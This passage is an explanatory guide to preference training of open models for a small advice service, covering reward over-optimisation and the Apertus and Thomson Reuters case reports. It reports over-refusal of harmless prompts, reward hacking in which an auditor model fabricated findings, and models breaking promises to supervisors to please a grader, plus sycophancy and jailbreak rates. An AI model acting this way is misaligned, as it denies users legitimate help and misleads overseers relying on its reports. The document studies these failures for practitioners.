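With b at 0.4, stopping at half the ideal KL loses only about 5% of the gain. Someone who watched only the reward model's score and kept training to a KL of 148 would lose the whole gain.

A KL of 20 is a long way from the starting model. If training discarded most possible answers and kept the rest in their old proportions, a KL of 20 would mean that the starting model produced one of the kept answers only once in 485 million draws. In practice the shift is spread over hundreds of tokens, so each token's probabilities may change only a little. The total shift is still large enough that a reward model might be unreliable.

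Larger reward models did better. In the reinforcement learning runs, a stayed about the same as the reward model grew, while b fell. In the example, cutting b by an eighth doubles the KL at the peak and raises the peak by a quarter. The size of the language model made less difference. A 6-billion-parameter model had less to gain than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, while training on the same comparisons four times did not improve it. Today's reward models start from much stronger language models, so the threshold may well be lower now. An advice service with 500 comparisons should still spend its next week collecting more rather than repeating the training.

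### Penalties and human checks

Gao and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty, the standard remedy for over-optimisation, did no more than stopping early. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. The small reward model's score was higher with the penalty, so those runs looked better than they were. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

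On this evidence, the penalty is a convenient way to limit optimisation automatically. But a developer has to set its strength before knowing where the peak is, and the reward model's score can't show when the run has passed it. Staff can judge this if the service saves a copy of its model at intervals and has them compare each copy's answers blind with the original model's. With 400 comparisons per copy, the margin of error on the win rate is about five percentage points. At two minutes each, the comparisons take about 13 hours of staff time per copy. The service doesn't need to find the peak exactly, because it is fairly flat.

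### Noise, unfamiliar answers and fresh labels

Random error in a reward model makes training less efficient, but it can't by itself explain why the gold score falls. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Gao and colleagues show that the true gain is then a fixed fraction of the gain in score:

> true gain = gain in score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

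If the two variances are equal, half of every improvement in the score is real. More training would still help, but more slowly than the score rises.

A fall in answer quality must have another cause, and Gao and colleagues mainly suspect answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, longer answers may always have been better in the training data, so the model keeps rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

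One countermeasure is to train several reward models and use the lowest of their scores, since the scores are likely to differ on unfamiliar answers. Suppose three reward models give a rambling answer 3.0, 0.4 and 0.2, and a clear one 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9. The rambling answer has the higher average, 1.2 to 1.0, but the clear one has the higher minimum, 0.9 to 0.2. Ensembles can reduce over-optimisation, but they help little if all the models make the same mistake. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on the same base model tend to share its biases, so an ensemble probably works better with different base models.

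Fresh labels deal with unfamiliar answers more directly, because people judge what the language model now writes. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit of splitting a run into k rounds, with a newly trained reward model for each. If a and b stay the same and the rounds' distances add up to d, the extra gain is b × d × ln k. In the example with b at 0.4, two rounds would raise the gain at the old peak from 1.79 to 3.03, and four rounds would more than double it. The researchers derived this result rather than measuring it, and they expect it to break down when the rounds get too short. Ziegler and colleagues found a clear benefit from fresh labels only for summaries.

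### What later experiments changed

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. Win rates followed the curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning, and the curve's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic. This result agrees with the *Ultra-DPO* comparison.

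The original experiment left open how far a given amount of preference data lets a developer go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained smaller ones, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on up to 300,000 of its labels. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly with

> √(the smaller of ln M and K)

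where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the limit on how far the policy may move. The formula fitted very well, explaining 97% to 99% of the variation.

They also prove an upper limit of this form in a simplified model, and it holds however a developer uses the comparisons. With M comparisons, people have judged at most 2M answers, so the best a policy can do is pick the best of those. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of N answers is on average at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. That limit is about 4.3 for 5,000 comparisons, or 10,000 answers, and about 4.8 for 50,000 comparisons, an increase of only 12%.

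The relevance of the data may matter more than its volume. In the proof, only answers that could serve as a reply to the given question count towards the limit, so a huge general dataset may contribute little to questions about housing benefit.

Aouad and colleagues recommend raising the KL budget in line with ln M. A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. But the advice service shouldn't copy their numbers into a GRPO run. Their experiments used best-of-n and a direct reweighting of answers, and Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement.

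Training on more reliable rewards can apparently go much further. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes four weeks of reinforcement learning in which capabilities kept improving with no sign of a plateau. The tasks included software, mathematics and tool use, where a program can often check the result. The advice service has few such checks, so Beam's results are not a good reason for it to train longer.

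### Length and agreement

Average quality can rise while an unwanted habit spreads. The formula for the optimal policy shows how quickly this starts. If a trait appears in a share f of answers, its share grows, as 1/β increases from zero, at an initial rate of

> f × (1 − f) × (average score with the trait − average score without it)

A trait that appears in 20% of answers and comes with 0.3 more reward initially spreads at a rate of 0.048, while one that appears in 0.1% of answers with the same advantage starts at 0.0003. The rate doesn't depend on whether the developer meant to reward the trait, so if careful answers also tend to be long, length spreads along with care.

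Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces trait selection decomposition, a formal framework for measuring such pressures. The framework is meant to identify which parts of training make a bad trait more common, so that developers can change those parts instead of only penalising the trait. The researchers verified it on several training set-ups and models.

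Even a slight preference among annotators can have a large effect. Suppose 20% of a model's answers agree with a mistaken user, and annotators prefer the agreeable answer 55% of the time. The score gap is ln(55/45), or about 0.2. Training raises the share of agreeable answers to 23% with β at 1, and to 65% with β at 0.1.

Length is the best-documented side effect. It accounted for part of the gain that Stiennon and colleagues measured in summaries, and Gao and colleagues saw trained models write very long answers where a short one would have been better. In the experiments on DPO-type methods, subtracting a length penalty from the score changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not cure over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models with a smaller KL budget, also relied more on simple features such as length, so a host with a small model and a small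 KL budget should watch length especially closely. Pairs in which the shorter answer wins are probably a better remedy than a penalty alone, because the reward model can learn from them when extra words are useless.

Sycophancy is harder to spot, because an answer that agrees with the user may also be correct. OpenAI had to withdraw a ChatGPT update in 2025 because it was too agreeable. The penalty that Gaebler and colleagues used against sycophancy worked well, but it requires extra answers to every prompt, written without the user's opinion. The advice service could apply the penalty only to the small share of messages in which a client says who they think is right.

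### False confidence and repeated answers

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 22,267 factual questions before and after post-training. They called an answer confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. Post-training made confident errors much more common in all five models.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
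|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% → 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% → 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 3% → 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3% → 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% → 23% |

The increases of 10 to 35 times overstate the problem somewhat, because the post-trained models were also confident much more often when they were right. The last column adjusts for this. A service could fairly safely send only low-confidence answers to staff if it used the base version of Qwen3-8B, but with the post-trained version, many answers would go unchecked and a quarter of those would be wrong.

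Part of the effect comes from the chat format, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. When Huang and colleagues removed these markers from the prompts of three post-trained models, the increase in confident errors over the base models shrank by about half for Mistral-7B, two thirds for Qwen3-8B and 85% for Llama 3 8B. Confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models. Huang and colleagues conclude that changes to the weights account for most of the problem, but the size of these reductions makes that doubtful.

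These models had been through several kinds of post-training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training. To separate the stages, Huang and colleagues followed public checkpoints in the Llama 3.1 8B family. Supervised fine-tuning narrowed the range of likely first tokens. Preference training then widened the gap between the model's top-ranked answer and the alternatives, including when the top-ranked answer was wrong. The last training stage used verifiable rewards, so the problem doesn't require a reward model.

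The DPO loss may explain this. It keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers widens, and never quite reaches zero, so long training keeps widening the gap. Huang and colleagues capped the gap according to how uncertain the model is. On Mistral-7B, this produced up to 35.3% (850) fewer confident errors than ordinary DPO and kept performance on general reasoning tests. Those figures imply that roughly 1,560 confident errors remained. Methods that don't change the weights, such as a defensive prompt, removed at most about 8% of confident errors while preserving nearly all the correct answers.

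Post-training also makes models repeat some wrong answers. Huang and colleagues drew ten new answers to each question that a post-trained model had got confidently wrong, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. In 68.4% of cases, the model kept giving the same false name. A common way to detect guesswork is to sample several answers and check whether their meanings differ. This method scored 0.78 at separating right from wrong answers for base models but only 0.51 for post-trained ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

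Lost variety can also stall GRPO, which needs answers with different scores, and it leaves best-of-n with nothing to choose from. A KL penalty preserves some variety, as does stopping training sooner. For questions about opening hours, though, the advice service benefits from getting the same answer every time.

### Rewards that teach more than intended

Models sometimes earn reward in ways that have little to do with the task, which is called reward hacking. Rosu and Wang (2026) describe a case at Anthropic in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model, Haiku 4.5, to question other models and uncover hidden bad behaviour. One reward scored how concerning its findings were, and another scored whether it had identified a planted behaviour. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established.

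Two changes helped. A judge now compared two investigations of the same model instead of scoring each alone, and half of the training cases had nothing hidden in them. Audit quality reached 72.7, compared with 68.0 for the larger Opus 4.6. The score for avoiding false alarms stayed at 99.6, and including cases with nothing hidden was essential to that. Realism also rose from 4.6 to 14.0, a beneficial side effect, since the reward didn't target it separately. For the advice service, the equivalent of a case with nothing hidden is a question that needs no caveat or referral. Without enough of these questions in training, the service might get an assistant that finds complications everywhere.

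In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that training on overt reward hacking increased misaligned behaviour on unrelated prompts. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as evidence that models can come to treat a grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task. It also mentions a partial countermeasure, inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the shortcut is allowed. This narrows the difference between what the developer asks for and what the reward encourages, though unwanted behaviour can still spread to other tasks.

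Højmark and colleagues also devised a way to measure how much a model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, and the other swapped these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The researchers used checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

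| Checkpoint | Promise broken when documents say the grader rewards completion | Promise broken when they say it rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap is more informative than the separate percentages, because both sets of documents discuss honesty and may have made the models more honest in general. This gap grew much larger over the run. On 14 tests of coding style, later checkpoints were also more likely to follow the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or developers. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set users against developers, with no grader involved. Deliberately training an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to reward hack had a similar effect, raising the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

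These results show why good behaviour under a reward model is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. A model that does what users want and a model that aims for a high score from the grader behave identically, and receive the same reward, whenever the two aims agree. More training examples help only where the aims conflict and the grader judges the answer correctly. The checkpoints lacked safety training, so the results don't describe the released o3.

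More varied training could worsen the problem by favouring reward-seeking, in which a model works out what the grader wants. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to explore when reinforcement learning favours this strategy over local habits that happen to earn reward, such as putting a mathematical result in a box. A local habit earns reward on one kind of task, whereas reward-seeking can earn it on every kind. If a developer spreads 10,000 samples over 100 kinds of task, each local habit gets 100 chances to be reinforced and reward-seeking gets 10,000. In the toy model, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate even if it was very rare at the start.

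The advice service is training its model for a single job, so its risk of this is probably much lower than that of a company training a general-purpose agent. But any further training can weaken a model's safety behaviour, so the service should repeat its safety tests after each round, using questions unlike those in the training data.

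## Case reports from organisations that train models they hold

Two organisations have described in detail how they trained models they hold. Apertus is a public project led by the Swiss universities ETH Zürich and EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS. Thomson Reuters, which sells news and legal information, adapted models that Alibaba had released. Both have far larger budgets than an advice service, but they had to settle questions the service would also face, such as who decides what a good answer is and how to tell when training has made a model worse.

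### Apertus 1.0 and its charter

Unlike most hosts, the Apertus team trained its own base models. *Apertus v1 Technical Report* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which the team trained on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages and released in September 2025. The team used only openly available text and left out websites whose owners had blocked AI crawlers, including pages collected before the block. A host that downloads a finished model cannot make these choices about pre-training, but it could copy, on a smaller scale, most of what the team did next.

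After supervised fine-tuning on about 4.2 million examples, the team used Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, to sort its prompts for preference training into ordinary and controversial ones. A prompt is controversial if the answer depends on a person's politics, in which case there may be no neutral answer. Other prompts, such as mathematics problems, are ordinary. The model agreed with human labels on 73% of 800 test prompts. The volunteers who supplied those labels also found the distinction unclear, and were unanimous on only 52% of the prompts.

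The final collection had 380,537 ordinary prompts and 72,698 controversial ones. For the ordinary prompts, the team scored answers with a downloaded reward model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2. For the controversial prompts, it wrote the Swiss AI Charter instead, because ready-made reward models generally don't reflect the values of a particular population. The charter has 11 articles and draws on Swiss traditions such as neutrality and consensus-building. Under Article 6, for example, the language model should educate people without giving advice that requires a professional licence. An advice service would probably want to write that article differently.

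Qwen3-32B then acted as the judge for controversial topics. It received the whole charter, a question and one answer, and output a number from 1 to 9. The team calculated the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each. For example, probabilities of 0.2 for a 6, 0.5 for a 7 and 0.3 for an 8 would give a score of 7.1. This separates answers that would tie with whole-number scores. The judge also compared the five best answers to each prompt in pairs.

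To test the scoring, the team had Qwen3-32B make a good answer worse in steps, then checked whether the scores fell accordingly. Qwen3-32B also judged the answers, so the test could easily miss a mistake that the model makes in both roles.

### A target for every answer

The formula for the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β)/Z, and Z is normally impossible to compute. The Apertus team used quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO), which makes Z easy to compute by replacing the reward with a rank. For each prompt, the team drew ten answers from its fine-tuned model and scored them. An answer's quantile reward, q, is the share of those ten that score no higher than it does. An answer that outscores seven of the ten gets 0.7, whatever the margin.

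With enough sampled answers, the ranks of the model's own answers spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original scores looked like. Z is then a simple average:

> Z = average of exp(q/β) for q from 0 to 1 = β × (exp(1/β) − 1)

Once Z is known, every answer has a definite target probability. Training reduces the squared distance from that target:

> loss = ( q − β ln Z − β ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) )²

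The loss is zero when the answer's new probability, divided by its original one, equals exp(q/β)/Z. These are the target ratios for three answers:

| Answer | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Beats all ten (q = 1) | 1.58 | 10 |
| Beats five of the ten (q = 0.5) | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| Beats none (q = 0) | 0.58 | 0.0005 |

DPO can lower the probability of a good answer as long as the bad answer's probability falls faster. QRPO penalises that fall because it gives the good answer its own target. It doesn't need preference pairs and can use scores from a reward model, a judge or a person. It converts the scores to ranks, which always have the same spread, so β keeps the same meaning whatever the source.

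The drawback of ranks is that they don't show how large the differences are. If ten answers about Saturday opening hours are all equally good, small errors in the reward model will still put one at the top and another at the bottom. GRPO has a similar weakness when it divides by the standard deviation.

The team divided β by the length of the answer, which brought it to about 0.03 on average. At that value, an answer that beats all ten has a target probability 33 times its original one. A short run with small steps probably stays far below that target. In the team's tests, QRPO and DPO did about equally well on the 8-billion-parameter model, and QRPO did better on the larger one.

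### Asking residents about the charter

The team surveyed 163 Swiss residents, recruited through the online panel Prolific and a laboratory at ETH Zürich. About 88% (roughly 143 people) passed an attention check. They read each article and said whether AI chatbots should follow it. On average, 91% answered "always" or "usually", 3% answered "usually not" or "definitely not", and the rest were neutral or unsure. The team's headline figure of 97.3% agreement leaves out the neutral answers.

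The survey is weak evidence for Hernández-Cano and colleagues' conclusion that the charter probably captures shared Swiss values. The sample was small and came from people who volunteer for studies. More importantly, hardly anyone objects to "preventing harm" or "respectful communication" in the abstract, and respondents did not see any answers the model gave under these principles. Two people who both want a chatbot to prevent harm may disagree about whether it should tell a tenant how to delay an eviction.

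A second task revealed more because it made people rank the articles by importance. Knowledge and sound reasoning came first by a wide margin. The article on collective decision-making, arguably the most distinctively Swiss of the 11, was among the lower-ranked. An organisation that writes its own charter would learn more by asking people to choose between answers, ideally including some written under a rival charter.

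### Apertus 1.5

For version 1.5, the Apertus team continued pre-training its 1.0 models, added images and audio, and rebuilt the post-training. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a post-training sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, with no trained reward model. Programs checked mathematical answers against known ones, ran code on test cases and tested whether answers followed formatting instructions.

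The team then did preference training, mostly through online DPO. For each prompt, the 8-billion-parameter model wrote 12 answers, Qwen3.6-27B rated them for helpfulness, and the team trained on the highest-rated and lowest-rated answers. The team had also considered rating truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following, but the four scores were so closely correlated that one was enough.

The same recipe made the 70-billion-parameter model's answers short and brittle. The team solved this by starting with ordinary DPO on a fixed set of answers from 24 other models, then moving to online DPO.

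In one comparison, the team isolated the effect of fresh answers by starting from the same fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model and measuring how often it followed checkable instructions on a test called IFEval.

| Training after supervised fine-tuning | IFEval score |
|---|---|
| None | 80.2 |
| Ordinary DPO | 80.0 |
| Online DPO, LLM judge | 86.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, automatic checks | 85.8 |
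| Reinforcement learning, then online DPO | 89.6 |

Online DPO did as well as reinforcement learning here, although its judge had no program to check the constraints. This is encouraging for an advice service, which can't write a program to recognise a good answer but could prompt a judge. Online DPO did much worse in the *CroCo* experiments, where the reward model's biases seemed to limit it.

The last stage trained the smaller model on the charter using self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), which uses written feedback in place of a score. Suppose the model's answer to the housing question begins "Yes, you have to pay back". A judge reads the answer and the charter, and writes that the answer should admit uncertainty. The training program adds this comment to the prompt and has the same model recalculate the probability of each token in its original answer. The comment makes "Yes"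 a less likely opening and "Often" a more likely one. The program then adjusts the weights so that the model gives similar probabilities without the comment.

The team used 8,354 prompts on sensitive topics for this, again with Qwen3.6-27B as the judge. When the model criticised its own answers, it followed the charter slightly better but did about 3% worse on mathematics.

All these runs were short. Each machine has four GH200 chips, which gives the following totals.

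| Run | Machines | Time | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO, 8B | 24 | under 12 hours | under 1,152 |
| Online DPO, 70B | 144 | under 12 hours | under 6,912 |
| Charter stage, 8B | 32 | 2 hours | 256 |

At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, the charter stage would cost about $770 and online DPO for the smaller model would cost at most $3,500. Neither figure includes the trial runs needed to find settings that work.

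### What the charter stage added

The scores below are for the 8-billion-parameter model, without the optional written reasoning.

| Test | Supervised fine-tuning | + reinforcement learning | + DPO | + charter stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter alignment | 33.4 | 34.3 | 56.8 | 66.7 |
| Chat (AlpacaEval) | 20.0 | 20.6 | 32.7 | 42.7 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 35.2 | 39.7 | 44.6 | 41.4 |
| Tool use | 32.2 | 39.8 | 52.9 | 48.2 |

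DPO raised charter alignment by 22.5 points, more than twice the gain from the training stage designed to raise it. For the larger model, preference training raised it by 21.3 points. The judges in those runs had not been asked to apply the charter. Alignment likely rose anyway because much of the charter describes qualities of good answers in general, such as clear writing and verified facts, and a judge of helpfulness rewards many of the same qualities. If so, a host that writes a charter should find out how much of it an ordinary judge already rewards and focus on the rest.

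The charter stage added almost ten points but lowered scores by about three points in mathematics and five in tool use. The team left it out of the 70-billion-parameter release because early runs had made that model worse at mathematics, which looked like a side effect of value training. After the release, the team traced the problem to a mismatch in how the two training stages had set up the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Correcting the mismatch made training stable, but the charter score rose by only 2.4%.

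### Refusing harmless requests

Training also made the models refuse many more harmless requests. Xu and colleagues measured this with the hard subset of OR-Bench, which contains benign prompts that resemble harmful ones. The smaller model refused 3.6% of them after supervised fine-tuning and 81.5% after the alignment stages. The larger model's refusal rate rose from 2.9% to 24.7% after reinforcement learning and to 67.6% after DPO. Most of the increase came at the DPO stage for both models, so the charter stage was not the main cause.

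Some of these prompts are reasonable to refuse, so part of the rise may be an improvement, though probably not most of it. Despite the extra caution, the finished 8-billion-parameter model was still vulnerable to jailbreaks. It complied with 1.3% of direct harmful requests, but with 31.5% of those that used a human-written jailbreak.

Training on the best and worst of 12 answers may have contributed. If a prompt sounds dangerous, a judge may well rate a polite refusal highest and a compliant answer lowest. Training then pushes the model towards the refusal, and unless the prompts include enough harmless ones that sound dangerous, the model is unlikely to learn to distinguish them from dangerous ones.

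An advice service gets many questions of this kind. A tenant might ask how to stop bailiffs getting in, or whether she can change the locks to keep out a violent partner. A service that downloaded the finished smaller model would have to test it on such questions before clients used it. The Apertus team published the model's weights after each stage of post-training, so the service could also start its own preference training from the earlier version that refused 3.6%.

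### Thomson Reuters

Thomson Reuters (2026) launched its own model, Thomson, in August 2026. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) report in *Thomson* that they built the large version from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B and the small one from Qwen3.6-35B. They started from chat models rather than base models to keep the abilities that Alibaba's post-training had added.

The team changed the model's values first, because it didn't want to inherit Qwen's way of handling politically contested subjects. It began by editing the weights directly, without any reward. It gave the model sensitive and neutral prompts and recorded its activations, the numbers the network computes while producing an answer. It then subtracted the average activations for neutral prompts from the average for sensitive ones, which gave a direction associated with the unwanted behaviour. Finally, it altered the weights so that they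 added less of this direction to the model's internal signal.

Many different edits remove the same amount of a given direction. The team looked for edits that mainly changed parts of the signal that have little influence on the model's predictions. These edits reduced unwanted answers as much as the usual method did, with 51% to 80% less KL divergence from the original model.

DPO then reinforced the change. Experts took answers from an early version of the model and corrected them to fit the Public AI Constitution, an openly written set of principles. Each corrected answer was paired with its original, with the correction marked as preferred and the original as rejected. An advice service could collect pairs this way with almost no extra work if its advisers already correct drafts before sending them. It would have to include some drafts that needed no substantive changes, or the model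 might learn that every answer needs another caveat.

Next came further text-prediction training on 200 billion tokens, about a third of them from proprietary documents such as case law and news, then two more rounds of DPO and a stage of reinforcement learning. The DPO rounds used several kinds of preference signal:

- For general questions, an LLM judge compared answers from several open models and ranked them. The judge never came from the same model family as the models it was judging.
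- For summaries and reports, a judge checked each claim against the sources. The team dropped pairs whose factuality scores differed by less than 0.10.
- For research steps that required a search, a program rejected any answer written without one. In the failures that the team examined, such answers typically cited about seven invented web addresses.
- For research plans, the team had no reliable measure of quality, so it simply preferred the plan from the stronger model.

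The training objective also included some imitation of the preferred answers. The team avoided a separate round of supervised fine-tuning because it had found that such a round made the model quickly forget other skills. The later reinforcement learning included rewards for citations, research reports and following the constitution.

The large model's scores changed as follows. Snowdon is a version of Qwen that has been through only the change of values.

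| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 |
| Adversarial safety testing | 95.9 | 78.8 | 93.4 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |
| Legal average | 73.3 | 72.7 | 78.4 |
| Overall average | 73.0 | 73.6 | 78.5 |

The change in political neutrality is very large, but changing the values also lowered scores in these tests by 17 points for adversarial safety and 24 for robustness. Later training recovered most of the loss. In a separate test with reasoning switched off, refusals of unsafe requests had fallen by only 0.8 percentage points, so a host that relied on that test alone would have missed the larger drop.

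### The price and the people

Chen and colleagues put the chip cost of the large model's final three-week training run at under $450,000. That is about 1% of the whole project's cost of about $40 million, which SiliconANGLE reports was spent over two years. The rest went mainly on staff, infrastructure and experiments, much of which the company expects to reuse.

The technical team had no more than three dozen engineers and scientists, and never used more than 368 B200 chips at once. It went from its first experiments with Qwen3.5-397B to finished models in three months. But the team was experienced, having grown out of a company that Thomson Reuters bought in 2024 for its work on legal language models, and hundreds of subject experts took part in the project, according to The Global Legal Post's *Thomson Reuters launches first proprietary LLM to take on legal AI startups*. Thomson Reuters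 also worked with Imperial College London and with DatologyAI, a firm that specialises in selecting training data.

A small organisation can avoid much of this expense by using a smaller model and training it less. The advice service doesn't need further pre-training on 200 billion tokens. It would still need somebody who can tell whether a drop in a score comes from the reward, the data or a wrong setting. The Apertus tokenizer problem suggests that even specialists find this difficult.

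### How far to trust these accounts

Thomson Reuters has a product to sell, and its own staff chose or built many of the tests. In its comparison with rival systems, experts rated more than 3,000 conversations without knowing which system had written the answers. Overall, they preferred Thomson Reuters' system to each of five systems using OpenAI and Anthropic models. However, it could search the company's licensed legal databases and the Reuters news feed, while the others used the open web. Its advantage was clear on legal questions but much less clear on general ones. The team acknowledges that it compared whole systems, so the result doesn't show how much the training contributed.

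Thomson Reuters' *Why we built Thomson LLM* mentions a tax law professor who preferred Thomson's answers to those of ChatGPT and Claude, and a university review that found its citations compared well with those of leading models. These outside assessments are useful, but the company selected them for a page promoting the model.

The Apertus results are easier to check because anyone can download the weights, data and code and repeat the tests. The team also published unfavourable results, including the refusals and the tokenizer error. Even so, benchmarks can't show whether people who use the model end up better informed.

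Neither account indicates how often projects like these succeed. A company that spent six months training an open model and found it no better than a closed one with a good prompt would probably go back to the closed model and publish nothing. Two published successes are therefore consistent with a high failure rate, particularly among organisations with fewer staff.

### Whose preferences count

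Both organisations could choose the principles their models should follow because they held the weights, but they relied heavily on other developers' models to apply those principles.

| Training stage | Signal | Where the signal came from |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 and 1.5, supervised fine-tuning | Examples only | Existing datasets and answers from other models |
| Apertus 1.0, ordinary topics | Trained reward model | Skywork-Reward-V2, built on Meta's Llama |
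| Apertus 1.0, controversial topics | LLM judge with the charter | Alibaba's Qwen3-32B |
| Apertus 1.5, reinforcement learning | Verifiable rewards | Programs and known answers |
| Apertus 1.5, DPO | LLM judge | Alibaba's Qwen models |
| Apertus 1.5, charter stage (8B only) | Written feedback | Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B |
| Thomson, change of values | Weight edit, then preference pairs | Experts and three open models |
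| Thomson, later DPO | LLM judges, a search rule, stronger models' answers | Open models, with experts' marking criteria for research |
| Thomson, reinforcement learning | Several rewards, including for citations | Thomson Reuters' own design |

Apertus 1.0 used its charter to score only 16% of the preference prompts. A reward model trained on other people's preferences scored the rest. Christian and colleagues found that reward models keep some of the values of the language models they are built on, so a Chinese model may not apply a Swiss charter quite as its authors intended. The advice service could reduce this problem by having its own staff mark a few hundred answers and checking how often the judge agrees with them, especially on questions where the service's policy is unusual.

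Changing a model's values also leaves most of the base model's knowledge unchanged. Apertus 1.5 declined to answer questions about invented people and things much more often than 1.0 did, with the smaller model's rate rising from 27% to 87%. But on short factual questions about real things, the smaller model's share of wrong answers barely changed, from 71.9% to 71.5%, and its share of correct answers fell from 18.8% to 15.2%. Thomson Reuters dealt with missing knowledge through further pre-training and searches of its databases, and the advice service could use search in the same way.

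### Setting the strength and checking the result

A host can decide how hard to train, but it has to find the right setting by experiment, and a setting that works on one model may fail on another. The Apertus team needed different recipes for its two model sizes. Thomson Reuters searched for the best mixture of DPO data on its small model, where runs took less compute. The mixture that worked best there would have done worse on the large model than one staff had chosen by hand, so the team had to continue the search at full size. This is a good argument for an advice service to choose one modest model and run all its experiments on it.

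Access to every intermediate version makes such experiments much more informative. When the Apertus team fine-tuned its smaller model on texts of ordinary length, the model's score for finding information in very long documents fell from 54.8 to 8.3, while its scores on short texts barely changed. The team noticed because it tested long documents separately, and it added another round of training that raised the score to 44.9. Researchers have also used the model's internal activations, which a customer who receives only text can't see, to detect endless repetition before it appears in the output.

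These checks take a lot of work. The Apertus team ran roughly 50 text benchmarks and still released its models with a serious refusal problem. Thomson Reuters reduced the work of routine checks by using only 10% to 15% of the questions from established benchmarks, chosen to cover different skills, and kept other tests for the end. The advice service could similarly run a few hundred of its own questions, including harmless ones that sound alarming, after every round of training.

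### Freezing a version and keeping data in house

A host can keep a version that works and return to it if a later one is worse. It can also average the weights of the two versions. Thomson Reuters did this after further pre-training damaged some of Qwen's original abilities. By choosing how much of each version to use, the team recovered most of the lost ability. After the same amount of post-training, the averaged model scored higher on both legal and general tests than one that had skipped the further pre-training.

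But a frozen model does not improve while newer ones appear. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM* (2026) notes that the company changed its base model during the project. Its technology chief, Joel Hron, says in The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base* that nothing necessarily ties it to Qwen. Being able to switch is valuable, but each new base means repeating the training and the tests. The preference pairs can be reused, although they may be less useful if the new model writes very differently. An advice service should therefore maintain its questions, staff judgements and test set, since these will outlast any model it trains.

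Training in house also lets an organisation use documents that it wouldn't send to a provider. Thomson Reuters limited what it had to expose during research even to its outside partner, DatologyAI, which used public documents in place of the proprietary ones when it developed its method for selecting training text. Thomson Reuters promises in its product information that it doesn't train Thomson on customers' data, but it has no comparable control over what Alibaba used to train Qwen.

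SiliconANGLE reports that Thomson's first use is reviewing large sets of documents in CoCounsel, the company's legal assistant, which will keep using outside models for tasks where Thomson has no advantage. Law firms that use CoCounsel can choose a different model for document reviews, but they can't retrain Thomson, so for them it is a closed hosted model even though it was built from open weights.

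## Licences and law for organisations that modify open models

Alibaba's licence allowed Thomson Reuters to retrain Alibaba's model, rename it and sell access to it. Other developers of open-weight models attach more conditions, and in the EU a host that changes a model enough takes on legal duties of its own.

### What the licences allow

The MIT licence, which was written for software, lets anyone use, change, distribute and sell the licensed material as long as copies keep the copyright notice and the licence text. Apache 2.0 gives much the same freedom, adds a patent licence and requires anyone who distributes modified files to mark them as changed. Both licences let a host keep its altered weights private or release them on closed terms, and neither limits what the host does with the model's answers.

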